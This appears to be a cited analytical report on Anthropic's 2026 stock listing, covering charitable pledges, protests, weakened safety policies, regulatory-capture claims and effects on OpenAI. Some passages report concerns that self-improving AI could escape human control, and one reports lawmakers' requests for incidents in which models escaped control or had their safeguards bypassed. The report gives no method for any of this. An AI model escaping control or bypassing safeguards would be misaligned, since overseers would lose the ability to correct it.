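Investors who bought in the last private round, in May, had slightly more than doubled their money by 3 December. The share counts and values in Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, imply that they paid about $58.80 a share, which put them 41% ahead at the offer price.

Earlier investors gained far more. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, invested $435 million for a stake that Cameron valued at about $7 billion, or 16 times as much. Other early backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

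### San Francisco

In June, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* suggested the listing could bring "a wave of wealth across San Francisco". Any effect on house prices is more likely to appear in the spring, because employees could sell only a tenth of their stock in November. A couple of thousand people with more than $10 million each could then raise the prices of expensive homes in a city of about 800,000.

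California's government stands to gain more directly than San Francisco's. If employees eventually paid the state's top income tax rate of 13.3% on all $232.5 billion, California would collect about $31 billion over several years. The real figure will depend on the share price, and employees who live in other states or donate their stock will pay less. San Francisco has no income tax, so it would benefit mainly when employees buy property and spend money there.

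### The founders' pledge

According to the prospectus, each founder has pledged "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes". The pledge therefore excludes their other assets. Anthropic says the pledge dates from the company's founding in 2021. Dario Amodei described it in a January 2026 essay, in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

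The founders' pledge is not binding. The prospectus calls their promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided (quoted in Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders may give to charities directly or use private foundations and donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. Donors get the tax deduction as soon as they contribute and have no deadline for recommending where the money should go.

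The Associated Press report by Pollard valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. For a single founder, it works roughly like this:

1. The founder started with 240 million shares, and 80% of that is 192 million. They were worth $15.9 billion at $83 and $23.2 billion at the 3 December close.
2. After the IPO sale and the donation, the founder would have about 45 million shares left, worth $5.4 billion on 3 December, as well as the cash from the sale.
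3. In mid-May 2027, about 69 million of the founder's shares come out of lock-up. Giving away all of them would fulfill only 36% of the pledge.
4. The remaining shares follow by November 2027. If the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales, a founder who wanted to give everything at once would have to wait until then.

The $112 billion includes the shares that the founders sold in November. The wording doesn't make clear whether they also intend to give away 80% of that cash, about $224 million each.

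### Where the money might go

The founders have not named recipients, but their past interests offer some clues. Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students sharing a car, they discussed which charities could do the most good. That question is central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will help the most people or animals. Its supporters have favored global health, animal welfare and AI safety.

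Pollard found that charities in these fields were already preparing. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their phones, has arranged a supply of cheap phones so it can reach many more people. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna founded, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expects more donors.

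Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that at least one founder would also soon give to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund in October, eight days before the public filing, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund received 846.8 million shares, 5% of the fully diluted count on 30 June and more than 6% of the shares outstanding after the IPO. The stake was worth $70.3 billion at the offer price and $102.5 billion on 3 December.

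The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, not an independent charity. Anthropic chose this form to have more freedom in how it gives. Because Anthropic owns the fund, Anthropic's board presumably has the final say over the money, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of that board. The company has promised more detail about the fund's governance in the coming months.

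The arrangement costs other shareholders little at first, because Anthropic still owns the fund. It costs them more when the fund gives shares away or sells them to pay for grants, because outsiders then own a larger part of the company.

Anthropic has suggested large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", which could include workers who lose income because of AI. It has ruled out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political donations. It has not given a date for the first payment.

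The board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly the offer price, which would put the first step at $124.50 a share. The shares closed less than 3% below that price on 3 December. At $124.50, 2% of the company would be worth more than $40 billion, so the clause could soon matter to shareholders.

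### Employees' pledges and the company's match

Anthropic has matched employees' stock donations since its early years. According to Canelakes, the company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. Early job postings offered the 3-to-1 match on up to half of an employee's stock grant. Someone granted 1 million shares could therefore pledge 500,000, the company would add 1.5 million, and charities would receive 2 million.

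TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the company will add $53 billion, both at $95 a share. That is 2.3 matching shares for every share pledged, which suggests that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate. The table shows the estimates at other share prices.

| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
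| Founders' pledge | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $164 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $102 billion |
| Company match | About 560 million | $46 billion | $68 billion |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | $29 billion |

Together these come to almost 18% of the fully diluted shares. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), gives roughly 20%.

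The match is expensive for the other shareholders. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* drew attention to this before the IPO. In the third quarter, donation charges turned an operating profit into a loss. If Anthropic issues new stock for the whole match, the 560 million shares will equal about 4% of those now outstanding. New investors, however, could read about the program before they bought.

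Anthropic has also made smaller gifts in cash or services. It pledged $50 million to a fund for Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local groups. It pledged another $150 million to Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help them use AI.

### Who should choose?

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, called the new wealth "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. At the 3 December price, the four promises were worth about $363 billion. By comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to all charities in 2025. If even half of the promised money reached good health programs, it would save a very large number of lives.

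The objection is that seven founders, a company board and thousands of employees would be choosing priorities that voters usually have some say over. Tax law also favors donating. A founder in California who sold $1 billion of stock would owe about $370 million in federal and state tax, while one who donated the stock would owe no tax on it. Some of that lost tax would have paid for schools or roads, but the donor chooses what the money funds instead.

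The comparison still mostly favors the gift. The charity gets the whole $1 billion. Without the gift, the government would have got $370 million and the seller would have kept the rest. Direct payments also weaken the objection, because recipients decide how to spend the money, though someone still has to choose the recipients.

As Sataua points out, the founders would keep voting control of Anthropic even after their donations. Yet Amodei argued in his January essay that the biggest winners from AI should give up power as well as money.

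### Paying the people who check Anthropic

Donations to AI safety groups create a different problem, because some of those groups test Anthropic's models or advise governments on how to regulate them. A group that depends on money from Anthropic's founders might hesitate to publish a damaging report. Even if the founders didn't object, they would have less to give if the report lowered the share price.

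Moskovitz and Tuna's decision to move their stake to a nonprofit only partly solves this. They cannot profit personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Rules like METR's against taking money from AI companies also protect a group less if most of the available money comes from those companies' employees.

These are concerns about incentives, and the gifts could also do a lot of good. Independent testing is expensive, and there might be much less of it if safety groups refused all money connected to Anthropic. The groups could reduce the risk by naming their donors, limiting how much they take from any one company's shareholders, and asking for several years' money in advance so that an unhappy donor cannot withhold the next payment.

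Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The ban on political giving covers only the Public Benefit Fund's stock, so the company, the founders and the employees can still spend other money on politics.

### Can anyone enforce the promises?

No charity can sue a founder for breaking a revocable pledge. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) reports that San Francisco nonprofits and AI safety groups can only guess what they will get.

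Effective altruist charities have a particular reason to be careful, because one of their biggest backers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud after his company collapsed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that the movement had learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder. Nothing suggests fraud at Anthropic, but a charity that hires staff based on the company's share price would also be short of money if the price fell.

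The public will be able to check some of the giving. As officers and directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei must report gifts of stock to the SEC within two business days. Private foundations publish their grants every year. Donor-advised funds are harder to follow because they do not have to show which donor's money went to which charity. If the Amodeis use these funds, the public will see that they gave the stock away but may never learn when the money reached a charity.

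## Protests, lawmakers and the charge of regulatory capture

On 19 November, as Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested at least eight people at protests against the company in New York and San Francisco. A statement calling Anthropic unsafe had come out the day before, and members of Congress and state officials had demanded explanations for much of the autumn. Some critics thought Anthropic was taking reckless risks, while others thought it exaggerated those risks to win laws that would protect its business.

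### The protests

Climate, socialist and community groups demonstrated outside Nasdaq's building in Times Square while Anthropic's executives rang the opening bell. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) described signs reading "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and "Freeze AI". Police arrested at least four people who tried to block the front door, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026).

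Stop Funding Billionaires, one of the groups, argued that insiders would be able to sell while working people's retirement savings stayed in index funds and took the losses. The timing partly supports this, because funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 have to buy Anthropic in December, before most insiders can sell. But the amount per saver is small: if those funds buy $6 billion to $12 billion of stock, someone with $100,000 in them will own about $750 to $1,500 of Anthropic. A wider collapse in AI shares would cost that person much more, since the index also contains Nvidia and other large AI companies.

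The New York protesters also objected to military uses of Claude, which Wilkins reports the US military has used in its war against Iran.

More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems. Police arrested four people, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, for blocking the doors (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

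### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*.

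The signers include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Leaders of PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they "disagree on almost everything" but see a danger in a company that believes its dominance is good for everyone (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

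The signers ask people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but they don't propose a law or a pause. A group this varied probably could not agree on a remedy. Some signers have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. These interests don't make the accusations false, and outsiders can check at least one accusation against Anthropic's published policies.

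### Did Anthropic weaken its pledges?

Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since 2023. These are the changes that matter most to the accusation:

| Version | What it said about dangerous models |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause training or delay release whenever the required safeguards were not ready. It could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency. |
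| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic would still hold a model back, but might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard for its next level of models no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing them. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause alone. It would consider a delay if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. |

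The pledges did become weaker. Under the first version, Anthropic had to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, almost regardless of what its competitors did. The February version in effect lets it release a model it considers dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparably risky one, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026), though a narrower form of this exception had been in the policy since 2024.

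"Quietly" is less accurate, because Anthropic announced the February change publicly and explained it to *Time* magazine. A spokeswoman said government policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, while safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level. The word better fits the May 2025 security change, because Anthropic made that change about a week before releasing the first model that had to meet the standard.

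The new policy also added regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals. In November, METR used one of those reports to show that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating. Outsiders learn more than under the old policy, but Anthropic has promised less about what it will do if the reports reveal serious risks.

The argument for the change is the same as Anthropic's argument against slowing down alone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns that this reasoning is dangerous because looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

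Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the old pledges were never very good. She argues that Anthropic focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected present harms such as fraud and ordinary chatbot errors. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes her calling the February change a way "to show that they're open for business". Anthropic made the change more than three months before its confidential filing, so it didn't have to tell investors that its own policy might force it to stop training.

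In September, a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", City AM reported. That can be true even if Anthropic's pledges have become weaker, as long as its competitors' safeguards are worse.

### What officials asked for

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Dario Amodei on 27 October, the day after the public filing. 杨亮 (2026) summarized the letter in *Anthropic一天两被问询*. Warren asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models and how the money from the listing would affect the risks. She also asked about spending commitments Anthropic could not cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. She wanted answers by 3 November.

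Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November gave the company's total commitments and the cancellable portion, which answered part of what Warren had asked. Anthropic probably had to publish those figures anyway. Reporting revenue from unconnected customers separately would have been more useful, because it would have shown how much of the growth depended on companies that also finance Anthropic.

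On the day of the listing, Warren and other critics warned that the IPO could threaten the whole financial system, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026). The danger would come mainly from lenders and suppliers that have borrowed or built data centers relying on Anthropic's contracts. Anthropic already has the cash for the next two years' bills, so the danger is not immediate, but it could grow as later bills arrive.

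Other officials made different demands:

- Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic in October to pause the IPO until it had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The comptroller helps to oversee the city's pension funds.
- Three senior House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other companies for a list of incidents in which models had escaped control or someone had bypassed their safeguards. They wanted to hear about new incidents within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved.
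- Officials from five Democratic-led states asked Anthropic to reconcile its warnings of catastrophe with its plan to list, as 夏军雄 (2026), in *Anthropic上市前遭质疑*, reported on 18 November. They wanted clearer plans for managing the risks and more accountability to shareholders, which is hard to provide when the founders control 50.1% of the vote.

Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, saw the same contradiction but wanted the opposite response. In a letter of 5 October, he objected that Anthropic was inviting Americans to share in its growth while warning that its technology might end humanity. He told Amodei to avoid alarmism and talk more about AI's benefits, according to 李 in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. If Anthropic had followed this advice in its prospectus, it would have told investors less about their risks.

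None of these letters delayed the sale, and the people who wrote them had no power to stop it. Some of those people will soon have more influence, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026) predicts that Warren will chair the Banking Committee, which oversees the SEC. A chair can call hearings and, with enough support on the committee, demand documents.

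In August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI, asking them to voluntarily provide information about recent security lapses. Both companies sent some, but Casar judged in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been as open as the letter asked.

### The regulatory-capture argument

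Regulatory capture happens when laws or agencies that should protect the public come to serve the companies they regulate. A company can benefit by winning strict rules that keep competitors out, or weak rules that leave it free to do what it wants.

Critics first accused Anthropic of promoting regulation for its own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. The investor Gavin Baker criticized its position on regulation again in August 2026. By the time of the listing, the MisAnthropic signers were accusing it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

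The argument has three steps:

1. Anthropic supports rules for AI developers.
2. Those rules cost small companies more, relative to their size.
3. Anthropic's advocacy therefore protects its position, and critics infer that this is its purpose.

The second step of the argument is often true of regulation. If a law required every developer to spend $5 million a year on compliance, a startup with $50 million of revenue would spend 10% of its revenue, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Whether the argument applies to Anthropic depends on which rules the company has supported and whom they cover.

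### Which rules has Anthropic supported?

Anthropic criticized SB 1047, a California safety bill, in July 2024. After legislators amended it, Amodei wrote to the governor in August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The governor vetoed it. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts the July criticism with Anthropic's support a year later for SB 53, a much weaker California bill that became law.

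California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains an extremely large model has lighter duties, and a startup that only builds products on someone else's model generally has none. Amodei pointed to the revenue threshold in his reply to Sacks. The threshold largely defeats the claim that these laws favor Anthropic over smaller competitors, because the companies with the heaviest duties are Anthropic and its largest rivals.

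A weaker version of the capture charge is still plausible. SB 53 requires much of what Anthropic already did voluntarily, so complying probably cost it less than it cost competitors with fewer safety procedures. That could give Anthropic a modest advantage over another large AI company, but it would not keep a startup out of the market.

In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Its private behavior looks less consistent. Warren and fellow Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote in October that in May a White House office had drafted a plan for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation of advanced models, followed by 75 days of testing with limited users. Citing press reports, they said the administration made the system voluntary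 after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected.

Those 135 days are about three-quarters of the six-month period in which Anthropic's newest models bring in most of its revenue, so Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to object. It could also have had reasonable concerns about how the government would run the tests.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The bill would override state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July.

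Both bills would require outside evaluators to check companies for catastrophic risks, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. A developer could then choose the cheapest and least demanding evaluator, which would give evaluators a reason to compete by lowering their prices and standards.

The draft would also make it difficult to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it, and the court would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider the harm from blocking the model, but would not have to consider the harm from releasing it. State courts and legislatures would be barred from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

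Hashim thought the draft improved on FRONTIER in some areas, such as company security and the risks of automated AI research. Mowshowitz was unsure whether passing the draft would be better than passing nothing, given how many state laws it would replace (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put some of the company's existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said its section on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft may not describe a company's ideal law, but argued that it still shows what the company is asking for.

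The leaked bill is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to drive out small competitors with expensive rules, since cheap audits would help those competitors too. It is better evidence for the second kind of capture, in which a company uses its reputation for safety to get rules it finds acceptable. The draft shows what Anthropic wanted, but Congress has not passed it, so it does not show that capture has occurred.

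### Political spending

Anthropic's $40 million for the campaign group Public First Action is about 0.03% of what the company raised in November, but it is a large sum in congressional politics. The money could help elect people who support stronger laws and make them more willing to listen when Anthropic suggests wording for those laws.

The other side had more money. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state AI laws, had raised about $125 million by the start of 2026. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Brockman's backing counts against the theory that safety laws protect the leading companies. If they did, he should have welcomed them, since OpenAI is as large and established as Anthropic in most respects.

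The spending doesn't reveal Anthropic's motives, because a company that sincerely feared AI would support candidates who wanted to regulate it, and so would one that expected to profit from the regulation. The two motives would lead to different behavior only when safety conflicted with Anthropic's interests. Its objection to mandatory government testing is evidence against its sincerity, while its dispute with the Pentagon is evidence for it.

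### The fight with the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. After the two fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic received a supply-chain designation that could cost it far more than the contract was worth, because it restricts defense contractors' use of Claude in military work. The designation is meant mainly for companies that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage or spying. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown in February 2026.

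Anthropic sued instead of giving in, and it was still fighting the designation when it listed. A company that mainly wanted favors from the government would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that its positions could invite "disproportionate regulatory action". Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, thought the company was right to worry.

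This evidence is limited, because prospectuses warn of almost every risk and a company can have enemies in the White House while trying to influence Congress. The dispute may explain the leaked bill, which Hashim thinks reflects the fears of a company that an unpredictable administration had already targeted. A rule that makes officials prove their case in court would protect Anthropic from a political vendetta, but it would also protect any developer whose model really was dangerous.

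### The worry about one company's power

People can believe that Anthropic's leaders are sincere and still think the company is becoming too powerful. If Claude learns to improve itself much faster than competing models, Anthropic could gain a lead that nobody else can close. Its leaders' good intentions would not give outsiders a way to correct the company's mistakes, and might make the problem worse if the leaders were so sure of their purpose that they dismissed criticism.

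In August, Baker raised an extreme version of this worry, saying people he trusted had told him Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic employee called this "completely false", and Baker thanked him for the correction but kept his broader objections, according to Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*. Anthropic's own warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power, together with its plan to keep developing it, is more serious evidence than the rumor, which is weak.

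Anthropic answers that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. That is a reason for Anthropic to remain a leading developer, but it doesn't show that the company should have the final say over its own models. The same worry applies to OpenAI and Google.

Amodei has said that well-designed rules can limit the power of the leading developers without harming competition. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reported that in August he also supported a regulator like FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers and ban them from the industry, but the industry pays for it and holds seats on its board. An AI regulator with those powers could limit Anthropic much more than the leaked bill would, as long as the developers did not control it.

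## What the listing changed for OpenAI and other AI companies

In November, Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from its stock sales, while OpenAI, its closest rival, raised $11 billion from private investors. The listing also gave Anthropic shares it can use in place of cash, and it gave everyone else a daily market price for a leading AI developer. But some of OpenAI's troubles that autumn began before Anthropic published its prospectus, so the listing can't have caused all of them.

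### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI announced its own confidential draft S-1 on 8 June, a week after Anthropic. It explained in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it announced the filing because it expected the news to leak. It had not chosen a listing date and thought that some of its plans would be "easier as a private company". SpaceX was also preparing its IPO, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) put the three companies' combined value at $3.6 trillion.

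By late June, OpenAI was leaning toward going public in 2027. One of its main considerations was SpaceX's stock market debut, in which the shares jumped and then fell sharply, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In August, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up.

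In September, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. He told Fortune that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He may well have meant it, but the company had already been considering a delay for market reasons. OpenAI made the decision more than a month before Anthropic's public filing.

### What OpenAI's leaders said about the debut

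Three days before Anthropic began trading, an interviewer asked Altman whether OpenAI could end up like Lyft, which fell far behind Uber. "That is not a worry," he said. Friar said that Anthropic's listing was good for the industry and for OpenAI, and that OpenAI didn't mind being second (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*). Executives who are raising money have little reason to say otherwise. Still, Lyft went public before Uber, so it is a poor example of the benefits of listing first.

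Altman was less generous on 18 November, when someone asked him about Anthropic's safety practices at a New York Times conference. He said he didn't know whether they were good enough, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called the "race dynamic in the fog of war" bad and urged more caution (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). By then, Anthropic had made public 335 pages about its business and risks, while OpenAI's draft prospectus was still confidential.

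### The two companies compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at the offer price, about $2.2 trillion on 3 December, both fully diluted | $1.25 trillion, before the new money |
| Annualized revenue | $81 billion in October | $50 billion at the end of November |
| New money in November | $117.6 billion | $11 billion, with up to $9 billion to follow |
| Cash and investments | Roughly $249 billion after the listing | Not public |
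| Computing commitments | $900.9 billion through 2045 | More than $665 billion, as reported in July |
| Status | Listed on 19 November | Confidential draft filed, aiming for 2027 |

OpenAI's commitments are about 13 times its annualized revenue, compared with 11 times for Anthropic, although the two totals may cover different periods and kinds of contract. The figures for OpenAI's funding and commitments come from *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

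Accounting explains part of the revenue gap, because Anthropic's figure includes the cloud companies' cut and OpenAI's excludes it. If 44% of Anthropic's sales go through cloud companies and those companies keep a fifth of those sales, Anthropic's revenue falls from $81 billion to about $74 billion, which is still almost 50% more than OpenAI's.

Anthropic was also growing faster. Its run rate rose 14% in October, while OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of both September and November. The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) reports that the November figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies a target of about $62 billion. OpenAI had struggled to increase sales since September, before Anthropic had any money from the IPO, so if Anthropic took customers from OpenAI in those months, it did so with its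 products.

### Cheaper money for computing

A company can raise a very large sum without listing. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March, slightly more than Anthropic received from its IPO and the private sale combined.

OpenAI found it harder to raise money in the autumn. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that the company had sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but accepted $1.25 trillion after some investors objected. The target for the round fell from up to $30 billion in October to up to $20 billion by early November. Friar said the round was unplanned and began when investors got in touch after an inaccurate news report that OpenAI was raising money.

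Raising $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion dilutes OpenAI's existing owners by about 1.6%. Raising the same amount would have diluted Anthropic's owners by about 1.3% at the offer price and 0.9% at the 3 December price. These differences are small, and they would reverse if Anthropic's shares fell far enough. A more useful advantage of being listed is the ability to sell stock to thousands of investors at a known price without negotiating a new valuation. Anthropic may have to wait until the spring to do this, because companies usually promise their underwriters not to sell more stock for several months after an IPO.

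Borrowing has not clearly become cheaper. Lenders still expected a junk rating after the listing, even though Anthropic had much more cash.

Private investors can also offer things the stock market cannot. During its funding round, OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the United Arab Emirates, where several of the investors are based.

### Shares to pay staff and buy companies

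If Anthropic and OpenAI each offered $10 billion of stock for the same startup, Anthropic would need about 83 million shares at the 3 December price, or 0.6% of those outstanding. The startup's owners could look up what the shares were worth and, after any waiting period, sell them on Nasdaq. With OpenAI's stock, they would have to trust a valuation that a small group of investors negotiated, and wait for a listing or a private sale. OpenAI might therefore have to offer more stock or pay partly in cash.

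The listing also affects hiring, because an engineer choosing between two offers can treat Anthropic's vested shares almost like salary once the lock-up ends. OpenAI can reduce this advantage by arranging private share sales for its staff, like those Anthropic's employees had before the listing.

Public shares can also make it harder to keep employees. Some whom the IPO made rich on paper may leave once they can sell, and OpenAI or a new startup could then hire them. Most employee stock remains locked up until 2027, so the first weeks of trading provide almost no evidence about hiring or departures.

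### What rivals can now read

OpenAI's executives can use Anthropic's prospectus to estimate its margins, see what it pays the large cloud companies and work out how much it depends on new models. If Anthropic spends only about 20 cents to serve a dollar's worth of usage, a competitor with similar costs knows it can cut prices a long way before Anthropic would lose money on each sale. Chinese developers, whose cheaper models some of Anthropic's customers already use, can make the same calculation. Anthropic will have to update its accounts every quarter.

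Anthropic gets much less information in return, because OpenAI has not had to publish its financial figures. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, it emerged in October that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested. AI shares fell sharply on the news (Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). They fell again on 4 December, after the report of OpenAI's missed targets.

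OpenAI will lose this advantage if it lists in 2027, because it will then have to publish its own accounts. Until then, it can study which parts of Anthropic's prospectus worried investors and write its own prospectus accordingly.

### A market price for OpenAI

The $150 billion cut to OpenAI's valuation came days before Anthropic filed publicly and almost three weeks before Anthropic's first price range. The correction to OpenAI's revenue is a more likely cause than the listing. It lowered annualized revenue from the $70 billion investors had read about to $50 billion, which raised a $1.4 trillion valuation from 20 times revenue to 28. The cut to $1.25 trillion brought the multiple down to 25.

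Since the listing, investors have been able to check that multiple against Anthropic's every day, but the answer has changed quickly:

| Date | Anthropic's value as a multiple of its October run rate | OpenAI's value at the same multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | About 18.5 | About $930 billion |
| Close, 24 November | About 18 | About $920 billion |
| Close, 3 December | About 27 | About $1.36 trillion |

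An investor negotiating with OpenAI on 24 November could have used Anthropic's price to argue for a large discount. Nine days later, OpenAI could have used it to ask for more than $1.25 trillion, though an investor could still have replied that a company with stalled sales deserves a lower multiple than one that is growing.

Before the IPO, some people expected Anthropic to be valued below OpenAI. Deutscher noted on 6 November that OpenAI's funding round could put its valuation above Anthropic's, because one of Anthropic's shareholders had suggested aiming for a valuation of about $1 trillion. Constantin reported that the opening trade on 19 November briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion.

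### Is there money left for OpenAI?

SpaceX and Anthropic sold about $180 billion of stock in their 2026 IPOs, including the extra shares. If investors limit how much they put into AI, the money they spent on those two companies makes it harder for OpenAI to sell its own stock. Garfinkle thought Anthropic wanted this advantage when it announced its filing in June.

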